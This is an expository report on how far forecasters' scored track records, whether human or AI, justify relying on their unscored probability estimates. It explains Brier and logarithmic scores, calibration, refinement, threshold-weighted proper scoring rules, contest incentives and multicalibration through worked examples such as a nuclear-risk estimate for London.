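# Using an expert's probability estimates for decisions beyond the questions they were scored on

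## Probability estimates, scores and decisions

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is, such as 0.7 (or 70%) for rain tomorrow. Weather services, forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and language models produce many such estimates. Once the outcome is known, anyone can grade the estimate against it, and the grades on many questions make up a track record. People who trust the record then use the same source for other estimates, including some that nobody will ever grade. In this report, an expert is any source of probability estimates, human or machine, and a question is scored if its answer became known and somebody graded the expert's estimate of it.

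Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters, published an estimate of this ungraded kind in March of that year, two weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine. To help people decide whether to leave London and other large cities, the group pooled eight forecasters' estimates and put the risk of dying from a nuclear explosion in London within a month at 24 in a million. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is about ten hours of expected life lost. Leaving would also take up people's time, through lost work and hassle, and the group did not recommend it.

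These eight people were worth listening to because of their forecasting record. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists scores for seven of them on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, where all seven beat the median of the other forecasters. On another platform, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, one of the seven, Eli Lifland, did better than the crowd on whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 and whether the chipmaker NVIDIA would acquire Arm by March of that year. Such contests tend to use questions on which informed people can disagree. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers picked its hundreds of questions so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The probability of a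 nuclear strike on London was far below 1%, and a month without a strike would provide almost no evidence on whether 24 in a million had been a better estimate than 240 in a million.

How far does a good score on a few hundred questions justify relying on the same forecaster's unscored estimates to make a decision? This question applies to AI forecasters as well as people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that people still have to learn how this success declines on other types of questions.

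### Grading an estimate

The most common measure is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau introduced to check forecasts without tempting forecasters to distort them for a better score. The Brier score of an estimate *p* is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An expert who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The expert's overall score is the average across the scored questions, and lower is better.

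Brier added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those calculated from "rain" alone. In his worked example of ten forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time (it rained on three of the ten occasions) would have scored 0.42. Halving these scores puts them on the 0-to-1 scale, at roughly 0.10 and 0.21. Good Judgment Open also uses the doubled scale, so Lifland's 0.23 there, against a median of 0.301, corresponds to about 0.12 against 0.15. Lifland says in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* that the gap is a bit inflated because he sometimes chose questions on which the crowd seemed very wrong.

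The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. An expert who gives 99% to an event that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of 4.6. At 100%, the Brier score rises only to 1, whereas the logarithmic score becomes infinite. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that experts get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

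An average of either kind depends on the mix of questions as well as on the expert. If an event happens with probability *b* and a forecaster always gives *b*, the expected Brier score is *b*(1 − *b*): 0.25 for a coin toss, but 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a set of 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A second forecaster, who has no skill on the rare events but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and so ranks higher. The first forecaster would still have been more useful to a Londoner worried about a nuclear strike, because that is a rare event.

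### Calibration and refinement

An expert is calibrated if events to which the expert gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. In the standard illustration, from Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, 30% of the events that received a probability of 30% turn out to occur in the long run. An expert can meet this condition while knowing next to nothing. Suppose that it rains on 60 of 200 days, and compare three forecasters:

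| Forecaster | Estimates | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate forecaster | 30% on all 200 days | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Sorting forecaster | 90% on 50 days (rain on 45), 10% on 150 days (rain on 15) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident forecaster | 100% on the same 50 days, 0% on the same 150 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | infinite |

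The base-rate forecaster and the sorting forecaster are both perfectly calibrated, but only the sorting forecaster gives anyone a reason to treat one day differently from another. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls someone who repeats historical frequencies a "lazy forecaster" and treats that performance as the baseline to beat. In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) describes two extremes among calibrated forecasters, a perfect forecaster who gives only 0% and 100% and is always right, and a useless forecaster who repeats the probability you already had.

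Refinement is how far a calibrated expert's estimates separate the events that happen from those that do not. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) measures it by grouping days that received the same estimate of the chance of rain. The calibration score is the average squared distance between each estimate and the frequency of rain in its group. The refinement score is the average squared distance between each day's outcome and the frequency of rain in its group. A lower refinement score means greater refinement, because the outcomes within each group are more alike. The two scores add up to the Brier score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every proper scoring rule has the same kind of split.

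The overconfident forecaster in the table sorts the days exactly as well as the sorting forecaster but gives them the wrong probabilities. This worsens its Brier score by only 0.01, so it still scores far better than the base-rate forecaster. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, warns that a forecaster who separates cases well can get a good Brier score even though nobody should take the probabilities at face value, but anyone who weighs a probability against costs has to take it at face value.

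### Decisions

DeGroot thought that putting numbers on uncertainty was "a sterile exercise" unless someone used them to make decisions. A decision problem consists of a set of options and a payoff for each option under each possible outcome. The expected payoff of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) describes a decision maker who uses a predictor's estimates in this sum in place of the true probabilities and picks the option with the highest total.

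Suppose an organiser runs an outdoor event on each of the 200 days. Hiring a tent costs 20, and rain without a tent costs 100. At a 10% chance of rain, going without a tent loses 10 on average, which is less than the cost of hiring one, so the organiser doesn't hire. At 90%, the organiser does. With the base-rate forecaster's constant 30%, the organiser hires a tent every day and loses 20 a day. With the sorting forecaster's estimates, the organiser hires a tent on 50 days, has rain without a tent on 15 of the others, and loses 12.5 a day on average.

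Whether to hire a tent is a threshold decision, meaning that the organiser acts if the probability of one event exceeds a set value, here 20%. Whether to leave London was also a threshold decision. For someone who would have lost 100 hours by leaving, it was worthwhile only if the risk of death exceeded about 228 in a million. Samotsvety estimated the risk at 24 in a million. A nuclear expert who reviewed the forecast estimated it at about ten times that, just above the threshold. Samotsvety attributed the difference, without reference to anyone's past scores, to the expert's assumptions about whether people could get out in time and to how the expert had averaged earlier estimates.

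The tent hires are also separable decisions, because the organiser makes each choice on its own and its payoff depends only on one day's weather. Other decisions depend on many questions at once. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by the forecasting company Good Judgment, reports scores for 16 US Senate races. The company's superforecasters, a title it gives people for their accuracy, scored 0.086, better than the prediction market Polymarket's 0.101, assuming that Mary Peltola would win the undecided race in Alaska. A newspaper that decides race by race whether to prepare a profile of the challenger has 16 separable decisions. But if a company must decide whether to plan for a change of majority, the payoff of that single decision depends on how many races go each way. The company needs a joint estimate, which gives a probability for each combination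 of results. The superforecasters and the market gave only a probability for each race, which doesn't provide a joint estimate.

### Error, residual and three kinds of correlation

Superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance in Iowa, and he won. The residual is the estimate minus the outcome, 0.52 − 1 = −0.48. The error is the estimate minus the probability that the best available information would have supported. If that probability was 60%, the error was −0.08. We can compute the residual once the votes are counted, but we can't determine the error from one election. The Brier score averages squared residuals, so it depends on both error and chance. If 90% and 10% were the best possible estimates for the 200 days, the forecaster who sorted the days that way made no errors but still scores 0.09.

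With this distinction in hand, it is easier to keep apart three things that people call correlation.

Outcomes can be correlated. For example, a national swing towards one party helps its candidates in both Ohio and Michigan. This correlation would exist even if the probability estimate for every state were free of error.

An expert's errors can also be correlated across questions, usually because they have a common cause. A forecaster who trusts a polling method that undercounts Democratic voters will set the Democrats' chances too low in every state where that method is used. Correlated errors are hard to identify from residuals alone. On the eve of the election, Polymarket gave the Democrats lower chances than the superforecasters did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all three. This is consistent with a Republican lean in the market, but also with prices that were as good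 as the evidence allowed and three related outcomes that went the same way. In Maine and Nebraska, Polymarket came closer than the superforecasters.

Several experts can make the same error on a question. When Samotsvety (2022) updated its nuclear forecast in October, one member recalled that superforecasters had reviewed their predictions about the invasion of Ukraine. They found that they had relied too heavily on certain base rates and underestimated Putin's willingness to take major risks. Averaging eight people's estimates removes their individual mistakes but not the ones they share. Experts' separate records also don't show how informative their estimates are when combined. DeGroot constructs a case in which two calibrated experts only ever give probabilities of 25% or 75%, yet a person who hears both knows for certain whether the event will happen.

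### Ways of going beyond the score

A decision can go beyond the scored questions even when it concerns the same events, because its payoffs may be different. When tents cost 20, an organiser who follows the overconfident forecaster hires on the same days as one who follows the sorting forecaster, and both lose an average of 12.5 a day. If the price falls to 5, the forecasts and their Brier scores stay the same, but the sorting forecaster's 10% now justifies hiring a tent every day, at 5 a day. The overconfident forecaster's 0% still leads the organiser to go without on 150 days, 15 of them wet, for an average loss of 8.75 a day.

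Combining estimates takes the user further from the questions the expert was scored on. In its October update, Samotsvety multiplied three estimates: 5.3% that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, 2.5% that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine, and 14% that a bomb would then hit London. The product is about 0.02%. When asked directly about a strike on London in October, the same forecasters gave 0.066%, more than three times as much. Nuño Sempere, a member of the group, preferred the product, though he thought it should have been the higher figure because it allowed more time for escalation. The second and third estimates were conditional on events that never happened, so they can't be scored.

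People also use estimates to choose among options. Samotsvety put the risk in San Francisco and most other large cities at 12 to 16 in a million. Someone who collects such figures for twenty cities and moves to the city with the lowest figure is selecting an estimate because it is low. Tournament organisers, by contrast, choose their questions before they see anyone's answers.

The new question may also concern another subject or a later time. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) distinguishes between comparing forecasters to see who has done better in the past and comparing them to decide who will do better in the future. He notes that a method suited to one purpose may not suit the other. The October forecasters' own chain of estimates included a step from existing conditions to later, different ones. One of them felt some ability to model the situation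 at the time, but thought that once somebody had broken the taboo on nuclear weapons, they would all be in uncharted territory.

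## How scoring rules reward honest estimates, and which decisions they stand for

The proof that the Brier score is proper, and so rewards honest reports, takes one line of algebra. Suppose that an expert believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The score will be (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not, so the expert expects

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

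The reported probability *q* does not affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only if *q* equals *p*. An expert who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 90% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

The same algebra applies if *p* is the event's real frequency rather than someone's belief. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) describes two hypothetical forecasters, Alice and Babur, who predict a long series of independent events, each with probability *p*. Alice believes the correct probability and Babur does not, so Alice gets the better score in the long run. This is why people use proper rules to compare accuracy as well as to encourage honesty.

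Absolute distance, |*y* − *q*|, is not a proper score. Its expected value is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which changes at a constant rate as *q* changes, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. An expert who believes 70% expects a distance of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an example in which someone draws one ball from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever ball comes out, a person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 is off by 4/3 in total, while a person who gives each colour zero, which cannot be right, is off by only 1. With squared distance the totals are 2/3 and 1, so the person who gives each colour 1/3 scores better.

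### The general form

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe all the proper rules at once, in a theorem that they credit to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971). They treat scores as rewards, so that higher is better. Take any convex curve *G* over the probabilities from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upwards like a bowl. When the expert reports *q*, draw the tangent to the curve at *q*. If the event happens, pay the expert the height of this tangent at 1, and if it does not, pay its height at 0:

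reward if the event happens = *G*(*q*) + (1 − *q*)*G*′(*q*)

reward if it does not = *G*(*q*) − *q* *G*′(*q*)

An expert with belief *p* then expects a score equal to the tangent's height at *p*, because the tangent is a straight line. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, and the tangent drawn at *p* touches it there, so no other report gives a higher expected score than *p*. If the curve has no straight stretches, *p* is the only best report and the rule is strictly proper.

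Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule comes from a convex curve of this kind. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in *p*. Under a proper rule, the honest report earns the highest expected reward at each *p*, so its reward follows the upper edge of these lines, which is always convex. For the Brier score, with its sign reversed to make it a reward, the curve is −*p*(1 − *p*), and the gap at *p* between the curve and its tangent at *q* is the (*p* − *q*)² from the proof. For the logarithmic score, the curve is *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). Statisticians have built similar rules for estimates of quantities and for joint estimates.

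### Scores as averages over decisions

Since there are infinitely many convex curves, there are infinitely many proper rules, and propriety gives no reason to choose one over another. *Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025) describes a second use for proper rules, which is to measure how well someone does by acting on the estimates. This use can give a reason to choose a particular rule.

An organiser can hire a tent for 20 and would lose 100 if it rained without one. Hiring on a dry day (a false alarm) wastes 20, and not hiring on a wet day (a miss) costs 80 more than hiring would have. Dividing both by their total of 100 gives a cost of *c* = 0.2 for a false alarm and 1 − *c* = 0.8 for a miss. If the organiser trusts the estimated probability of rain, *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*c* from hiring and *q*(1 − *c*) from not hiring. The organiser therefore hires if *q* is greater than *c*, so the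 cost of a false alarm is also the threshold for acting.

Now suppose that the price of the tent could be anything, with every *c* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it rains, the organiser will have gone without a tent whenever *c* was above *q*, and each of those misses costs 1 − *c*. The average loss is

∫ from *q* to 1 of (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *q*)²/2.

If it stays dry, the organiser will have hired for nothing whenever *c* was below *q*, at a cost of *c* each time. The average loss is

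∫ from 0 to *q* of *c* d*c* = *q*²/2.

In both cases, the expert's Brier score is twice the average loss of people who act on the expert's estimates, if their thresholds for acting are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Schervish showed in 1989 that other proper rules are also averages of this kind, but with a different weight *w*(*c*) on each threshold. The score is the integral of (1 − *c*)*w*(*c*) from *q* to 1 if the event happens, and of *c* *w*(*c*) from 0 to *q* if it does not. Levinstein interprets *w*(*c*) as the chance of facing a decision with threshold *c*, multiplied by the stakes of that decision. *w*(*c*) also equals the second derivative of the curve *G*, so the rule puts most weight on thresholds where the curve bends most sharply.

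| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Weight on threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − *q*)² | *q*² | 2 everywhere |
| Logarithmic | −ln *q* | −ln(1 − *q*) | 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), greatest near 0 and 1 |
| Spherical | 1 − *q*/√(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²) | 1 − (1 − *q*)/√(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²) | (2*c*² − 2*c* + 1)^(−3/2), greatest at 0.5 |
| Share of wrong yes-or-no calls | 1 if *q* is 0.5 or less | 1 if *q* is above 0.5 | all at 0.5 |

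The last rule is proper but not strictly proper, because an expert who believes 70% can expect the same score from reporting 51% or 99%. The rule equals one minus accuracy, as machine-learning researchers use the term. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences for *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Accuracy is the right measure for someone whose threshold for acting is exactly 50%, because a false alarm is as bad as a miss for them.

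Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which decisions count. Baranovski (2026) points out in *One Curve, Different Weights* that the Brier score gives a threshold of 90% as much weight as one of 5%, even for a person who only ever uses one of them. The Brier score gives all the thresholds below 1% a combined 1% of the weight. The logarithmic score gives the thresholds between 0.1% and 1% about as much weight as those between 10% and 50%. Levinstein thinks this suits the question of whether his house will burn down, but only up to a point. The difference between 1% and 0.01% would change how much insurance he buys, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million would not, and the logarithmic score keeps adding weight for thresholds all the way down to zero.

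Flores and colleagues present a medical case in which the choice of best model depends on the weights given to different thresholds. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, but guidelines disagree on whether that threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The range from 1.66% to 3% makes up only 1.3% of the thresholds that the Brier score covers. The researchers compared four models, including one they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst overall Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others.

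They then scored the models on the disputed range alone. They moved every estimate outside the range to the nearer endpoint, computed the squared error, and subtracted the part that even a perfect forecaster would incur. Estimates of 4% and 40% then count the same, since the patient would be offered the drug in either case. The 2% model had the lowest loss on this measure, 0.000545 against 0.000662. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected this model, even though it was the best for its patients.

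### An expert who rounds 3% to zero

An otherwise perfect expert might round small probabilities down, reporting 0 when the right probability is 3%. By the formula in the proof, this adds 0.03² = 0.0009 to the expected Brier score on each such question. The gap between the superforecasters and Polymarket on the Senate races was 0.015, more than sixteen times as large.

Suppose someone who relies on this expert can pay 1 to prevent a loss of 100. At a 3% probability, going without protection costs 3 on average, so paying is worthwhile. But the expert has reported 0, so the user does not pay. On average, this costs the user 2 more per decision than paying would, or 2,000 over a thousand such decisions.

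Both figures can be right because the Brier score averages losses over all thresholds. Rounding 3% to 0 changes what people do only if their threshold, *c*, lies between 0 and 3%. They then lose an extra 0.03 − *c*, measured in units of the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 0.00045, and doubling it gives 0.0009. The user in the example has a threshold of 1% and loses 0.02 units, each worth 100. The Brier score averages this loss with the zero losses of everyone whose threshold is above 3%.

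Under the logarithmic score, the expert's record would become infinitely bad the first time one of these events happened. If the expert rounds 3% to 0.1% instead, the expected Brier score on such a question worsens by about 3%, from 0.0291 to 0.0299, while the expected logarithmic score worsens by more than half, from 0.135 to 0.208. The user still doesn't pay and loses 2. The logarithmic score is the better warning for people who insure against unlikely events, although neither score is in the units of their losses.

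### Rankings that change with the rule

Researchers long thought that the choice among proper rules hardly mattered in practice. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers (2013) quote a 1970 statement that different rules lead to "essentially the same rankings" of forecasters. They tested this on forecasts of world events that members of the public had made on a website called ACES. More than 1,000 people had answered over 200 questions, but they chose their own questions, so it was hard to find people who had answered the same ones. The researchers found ten forecasters with 21 yes-or-no questions in common.

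The Brier and logarithmic rankings of these ten forecasters had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. One forecaster came third by the Brier score but last by the logarithmic score, after making extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. A third rule, with most of its weight on thresholds around 75%, gave a ranking closer to the Brier ranking (a correlation of 0.81), but the forecaster it ranked first was only sixth by the Brier score. Some of the ten had nearly equal scores, and small differences can move them several places, so the correlation of 0.15 may not be typical of larger groups.

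Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 forecasters, each of whom had answered at least eight questions, with the crowd's average estimate on the same questions. The crowd beat 519 of them (83%) by the Brier score, an example of the familiar "wisdom of crowds", but only 333 (53%) under a strictly proper rule that concentrates on low thresholds. In these data, an event always meant a change from the status quo, such as a new leader or a new conflict. The crowd's average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it assigned too low a probability to some changes that did occur. Individuals predicted change more often and so avoided the largest penalties.

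That rule is unusual. It barely distinguishes between estimates above about 70%, and Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend it for general use. They found that rankings stayed fairly similar among rules with the same balance between false alarms and misses, unless that balance was extreme. Someone who knows roughly how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm can therefore choose a suitable rule without settling its exact shape. But the exact shape can still matter to anyone who prepares for rare disasters, because their balance is extreme.

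### Calibrated experts on whom every rule agrees

Some comparisons come out the same under every proper rule. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proves the result they rest on, which is that a score under any proper rule splits into calibration and refinement. The calibration part is the average gap between curve and tangent. The refinement part is the score the expert would have received by replacing each estimate with the frequency of the event in its group.

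For calibrated experts the calibration part is zero, so their expected scores differ only through refinement. DeGroot and Fienberg call expert A at least as refined as expert B if someone who sees only A's estimates could use them and a random device, such as a coin, to produce calibrated estimates with the same distribution as B's. For example, someone who sees the sorting forecaster's estimates can imitate the base-rate forecaster by ignoring those estimates and saying 30% every day. If A is at least as refined as B, a user can achieve anything with A's estimates that they could achieve with B's. DeGroot concludes that you would choose to learn A's prediction over B's whatever decision you had to make. If A's estimates also differ in distribution from B's, A gets the better expected score under every strictly proper rule.

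Often neither expert is more refined than the other. Suppose a third calibrated forecaster covers the same 200 days, of which 60 are wet. This forecaster says 0% on 100 dry days and 60% on the other 100, which include all 60 wet days. Nobody could imitate this forecaster using only the sorting forecaster's estimates, or the reverse.

| | Sorting forecaster | Third forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 90% on 50 days, 10% on 150 | 60% on 100 days, 0% on 100 |
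| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Organiser's average daily loss, tent at 20 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Organiser's average daily loss, tent at 50 | 20 | 25 |

The sorting forecaster scores better under both rules. Yet an organiser who pays 20 for a tent does better with the third forecaster, whose estimates never lead to a wet day without cover. The sorting forecaster becomes the better choice once a tent costs more than 30. As DeGroot notes, each strictly proper rule turns the partial ordering by refinement into a complete ranking. For a pair like this one, the ranking depends on how the rule weights different thresholds, so the lower-ranked forecaster may be better at a particular user's threshold, even though both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and have reported exactly what they believe.

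### What the incentive leaves out

The proof of propriety assumes the expert wants the best expected score. DeGroot and Fienberg saw little reason to believe this of real forecasters, who may care more about their reputation or about the effect of a forecast on its readers. Paying them according to the score helps, but people who dislike risk do not simply maximise their expected payment. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* finds that this kind of distortion often affects the logarithmic score least.

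Scoring also gives experts no reason to be honest on questions that will never be scored. If a question has a chance *s* of being scored, regardless of what the expert reports, the expected Brier penalty for reporting *q* instead of their true estimate *p* is *s*(*p* − *q*)². When *s* = 0, the expert can report anything without penalty. Conditional questions come close to this when the condition is unlikely. Samotsvety's 2.5% estimate that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine applied only if Russia first used a nuclear weapon there, which the group gave a 5.3% probability. If the forecasters had been paid by Brier score, the expected penalty for misreporting the 2.5% would have been about a twentieth of the penalty on a question certain to be scored. A related problem arises when the estimate itself determines what people do, and therefore which outcomes can be observed.

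Scoring rules give forecasters almost no incentive to be honest about rare events or to research them, even if the forecasts are certain to be scored. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk of dying in a nuclear strike on London is 24 in a million but reports 240 in a million. Someone who would lose 100 hours by leaving has a threshold of 228 in a million, so they would leave if they trusted the report. Yet the false report worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only about 0.00000005, or about one two-hundredth of a cent at $1,000 per point. The expected penalty under the logarithmic score is more than 3,000 times as large, but still only 0.00016. Even research that showed for certain whether the event would happen would improve the expected Brier score by only 0.000024.

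According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), most real-world forecasting takes the form of contests that reward only the highest-ranked participants, which can encourage people to take big risks instead of reporting their beliefs. Suppose ten people compete on one question, all of them believe the probability is 70%, and the best score wins. If everyone reports 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning the tie-break. If one person reports 71% while the others stay at 70%, that person wins whenever the event happens, a 70% chance. Reporting 60% instead would win whenever the event doesn't happen. That 30% chance is still three times the chance from reporting honestly, although the expected Brier score is slightly worse.

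*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) explains that contestants may prefer to predict a surprising scenario rather than the likely one because, if the likely outcome occurs, everybody else will have predicted it too. The title of superforecaster can have the same effect as a prize. Good Judgment Open reserved it for people in the top 2% with more than 100 predictions, and aiming for the top 2% is different from aiming to be as accurate as possible.

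How much this distorts real forecasts depends on the contest. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* predicts a larger effect when there are fewer questions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that having many questions does not remove the effect. It also finds that two contestants report almost honestly when both think they can win and neither is at all sure of it, and predicts that this will hold in geopolitical contests, where the number of questions is not too large. However, the result covers only two contestants. A platform that rewards the top 2% must have at least fifty, and a forecaster in a large field has more to gain from standing out.

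## What calibration guarantees to someone who acts on the estimates

Suppose the sorting forecaster tells an organiser that there is a 10% chance of rain, and the organiser picks the option that would be cheaper on average if 10% were the true probability. If the forecaster's estimates are calibrated, no other rule that uses only the estimates does better on average. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) states this as a theorem for any decision whose payoff depends only on the action and on whether the event happens.

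To prove it, sort the cases into groups that received the same estimate, and take the group with estimate *v*. A rule that uses only the estimate has to treat every case in this group alike. Write *u*(*a*, 1) for the payoff of action *a* if the event happens and *u*(*a*, 0) for its payoff if it does not. Because the estimates are calibrated, the event happens in a fraction *v* of the group, so the average payoff of *a* in the group is

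*v* *u*(*a*, 1) + (1 − *v*) *u*(*a*, 0).

Someone who trusts the estimate calculates this same sum and picks the action that makes it largest. They therefore choose the best action in every group and get the best average overall.

They also get the average payoff they expected. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls these two guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". With tents at 20, an organiser who trusts the sorting forecaster expects to lose 12.5 a day and does. An organiser who trusts the overconfident forecaster also loses 12.5 a day but expects to lose only 5, because a 0% forecast seems to rule out any loss. This organiser is surprised but has no regret, since no other use of the same forecasts would have cost less. With tents at 5, the same organiser has a regret, because trusting the forecasts costs 3.75 a day more than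 hiring a tent every day. Foster and Hart prove that this regret equals the forecaster's calibration score if the score comes from the proper scoring rule that matches the user's payoffs.

The converse of the theorem also holds. If the event happens with frequency *r* in a group that received a different estimate *v*, somebody loses by trusting that estimate. Suppose a person has to name a number and receives 1 minus its Brier score. The formula that proves the Brier score is proper shows that naming *v* instead of *r* lowers their average payoff by (*r* − *v*)². So everyone can trust the estimates, whatever their payoffs, if and only if the estimates are calibrated.

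### Conditions of the theorem

The theorem compares trust only with other rules that use the estimate, so it holds even for the base-rate forecaster's constant 30%, which gives the organiser no information specific to any particular day.

The payoff must also depend only on the action and the scored event. Suppose that high wind makes a tent useless on half of all wet days. At a 30% chance of rain, a tent then saves 15 on average, so it is not worth 20. An organiser who knows about the wind can adjust the payoffs, as long as the proportion of wet days that are windy is the same at every estimate. If the wind comes mainly on days with a 90% forecast, the organiser needs to know how often wind and rain occur together at each estimate, and cannot learn this from calibrated estimates of rain alone.

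Simeone describes a risk-averse user who maximises the payoff they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 95%, rather than the average payoff. At 95%, such an organiser hires a tent whenever the chance of rain exceeds 5%, as long as the tent costs less than 100. Calibrated estimates still work for each day's decision, because rain is as frequent as predicted among days given the same estimate. But they don't show how much the organiser could lose over a whole season. An organiser who hires no tents for ten days a season, each with a 10% chance of rain, loses 100 per season on average, whether the wet days are scattered across seasons or all fall in one season out of ten.

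The last condition is that the user faces the same mix of cases as the scored population. A forecaster might cover two regions, one where it rains on 90% of days and one where it rains on 10%, and say 50% every day for both. If each region contributes the same number of days, it rains on half of the days overall, so the forecaster is calibrated. A stallholder in the dry region can protect the stock for 0.3 a day or risk losing 1 if it rains. At 50%, the expected loss without protection is 0.5 a day, so the stallholder pays for protection. Because it rains there on only 10% of days, going without would have cost an average of 0.1 a day.

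A company with stalls in both regions also pays 0.3 a day per stall, but it couldn't have used the forecast better, since never protecting would have cost 0.5. In the wet region, the forecast harms people whose protection is expensive. If protection costs 0.7, they go without it and lose an average of 0.9 a day. The forecast can also harm the company if the mix of regions changes. If four-fifths of its days come from the dry region, it rains on 26% of them, so going without protection would cost 0.26 a day per stall instead of 0.3.

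### Calibration within many groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) discusses the same fault in loan decisions. A lender's algorithm could give everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying. Its estimates would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would refuse members who were likely to repay along with the rest. Calibration for large groups such as races or sexes does not prevent this.

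Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires the estimates to be calibrated within every group on a long list, including overlapping groups. If the list contains the two regions, the forecaster can no longer say 50% every day, because in the dry region it rains on only 10% of the days with that forecast. The stallholder there can then trust the estimates. A user in a wet valley inside the dry region still has no guarantee unless the valley is also on the list.

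The groups have to be recognisable in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who correctly gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's but were given a much higher chance of rain. Nobody could have picked out those sunny days beforehand, so the researchers consider only groups that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as all combinations of four attributes.

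Their algorithm finds a group and a level of estimate at which the estimates are too high or too low on average, shifts those estimates by the average gap, and repeats. If the gap is *δ* and the affected cases make up a share *m* of the population, the correction reduces the average squared error by *mδ*². The squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections eventually stop, and the final estimates are at least as accurate as the original ones.

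The search can be slow because the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and with 100 yes-or-no attributes, combinations of four can define about 63 million groups. The search can be faster if an efficient method can find a group with a systematic gap without checking them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding such a group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory in which the learner must find a rule that beats guessing on noisy data whenever a good enough rule exists.

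*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a learner needs about 1/*ε*³ cases, apart from logarithmic factors, to bring the expected calibration error below *ε* for every group on the list. This error is the average absolute gap between each estimate and the frequency of the event in its group. Calibration alone needs about 1/*ε*² cases, because the learner can measure the overall frequency and give it as the estimate every time. For an error of 0.01, these rates suggest a million cases for multicalibration and ten thousand for calibration alone. The original multicalibration algorithm's guarantee required about 1/*ε*⁷ cases.

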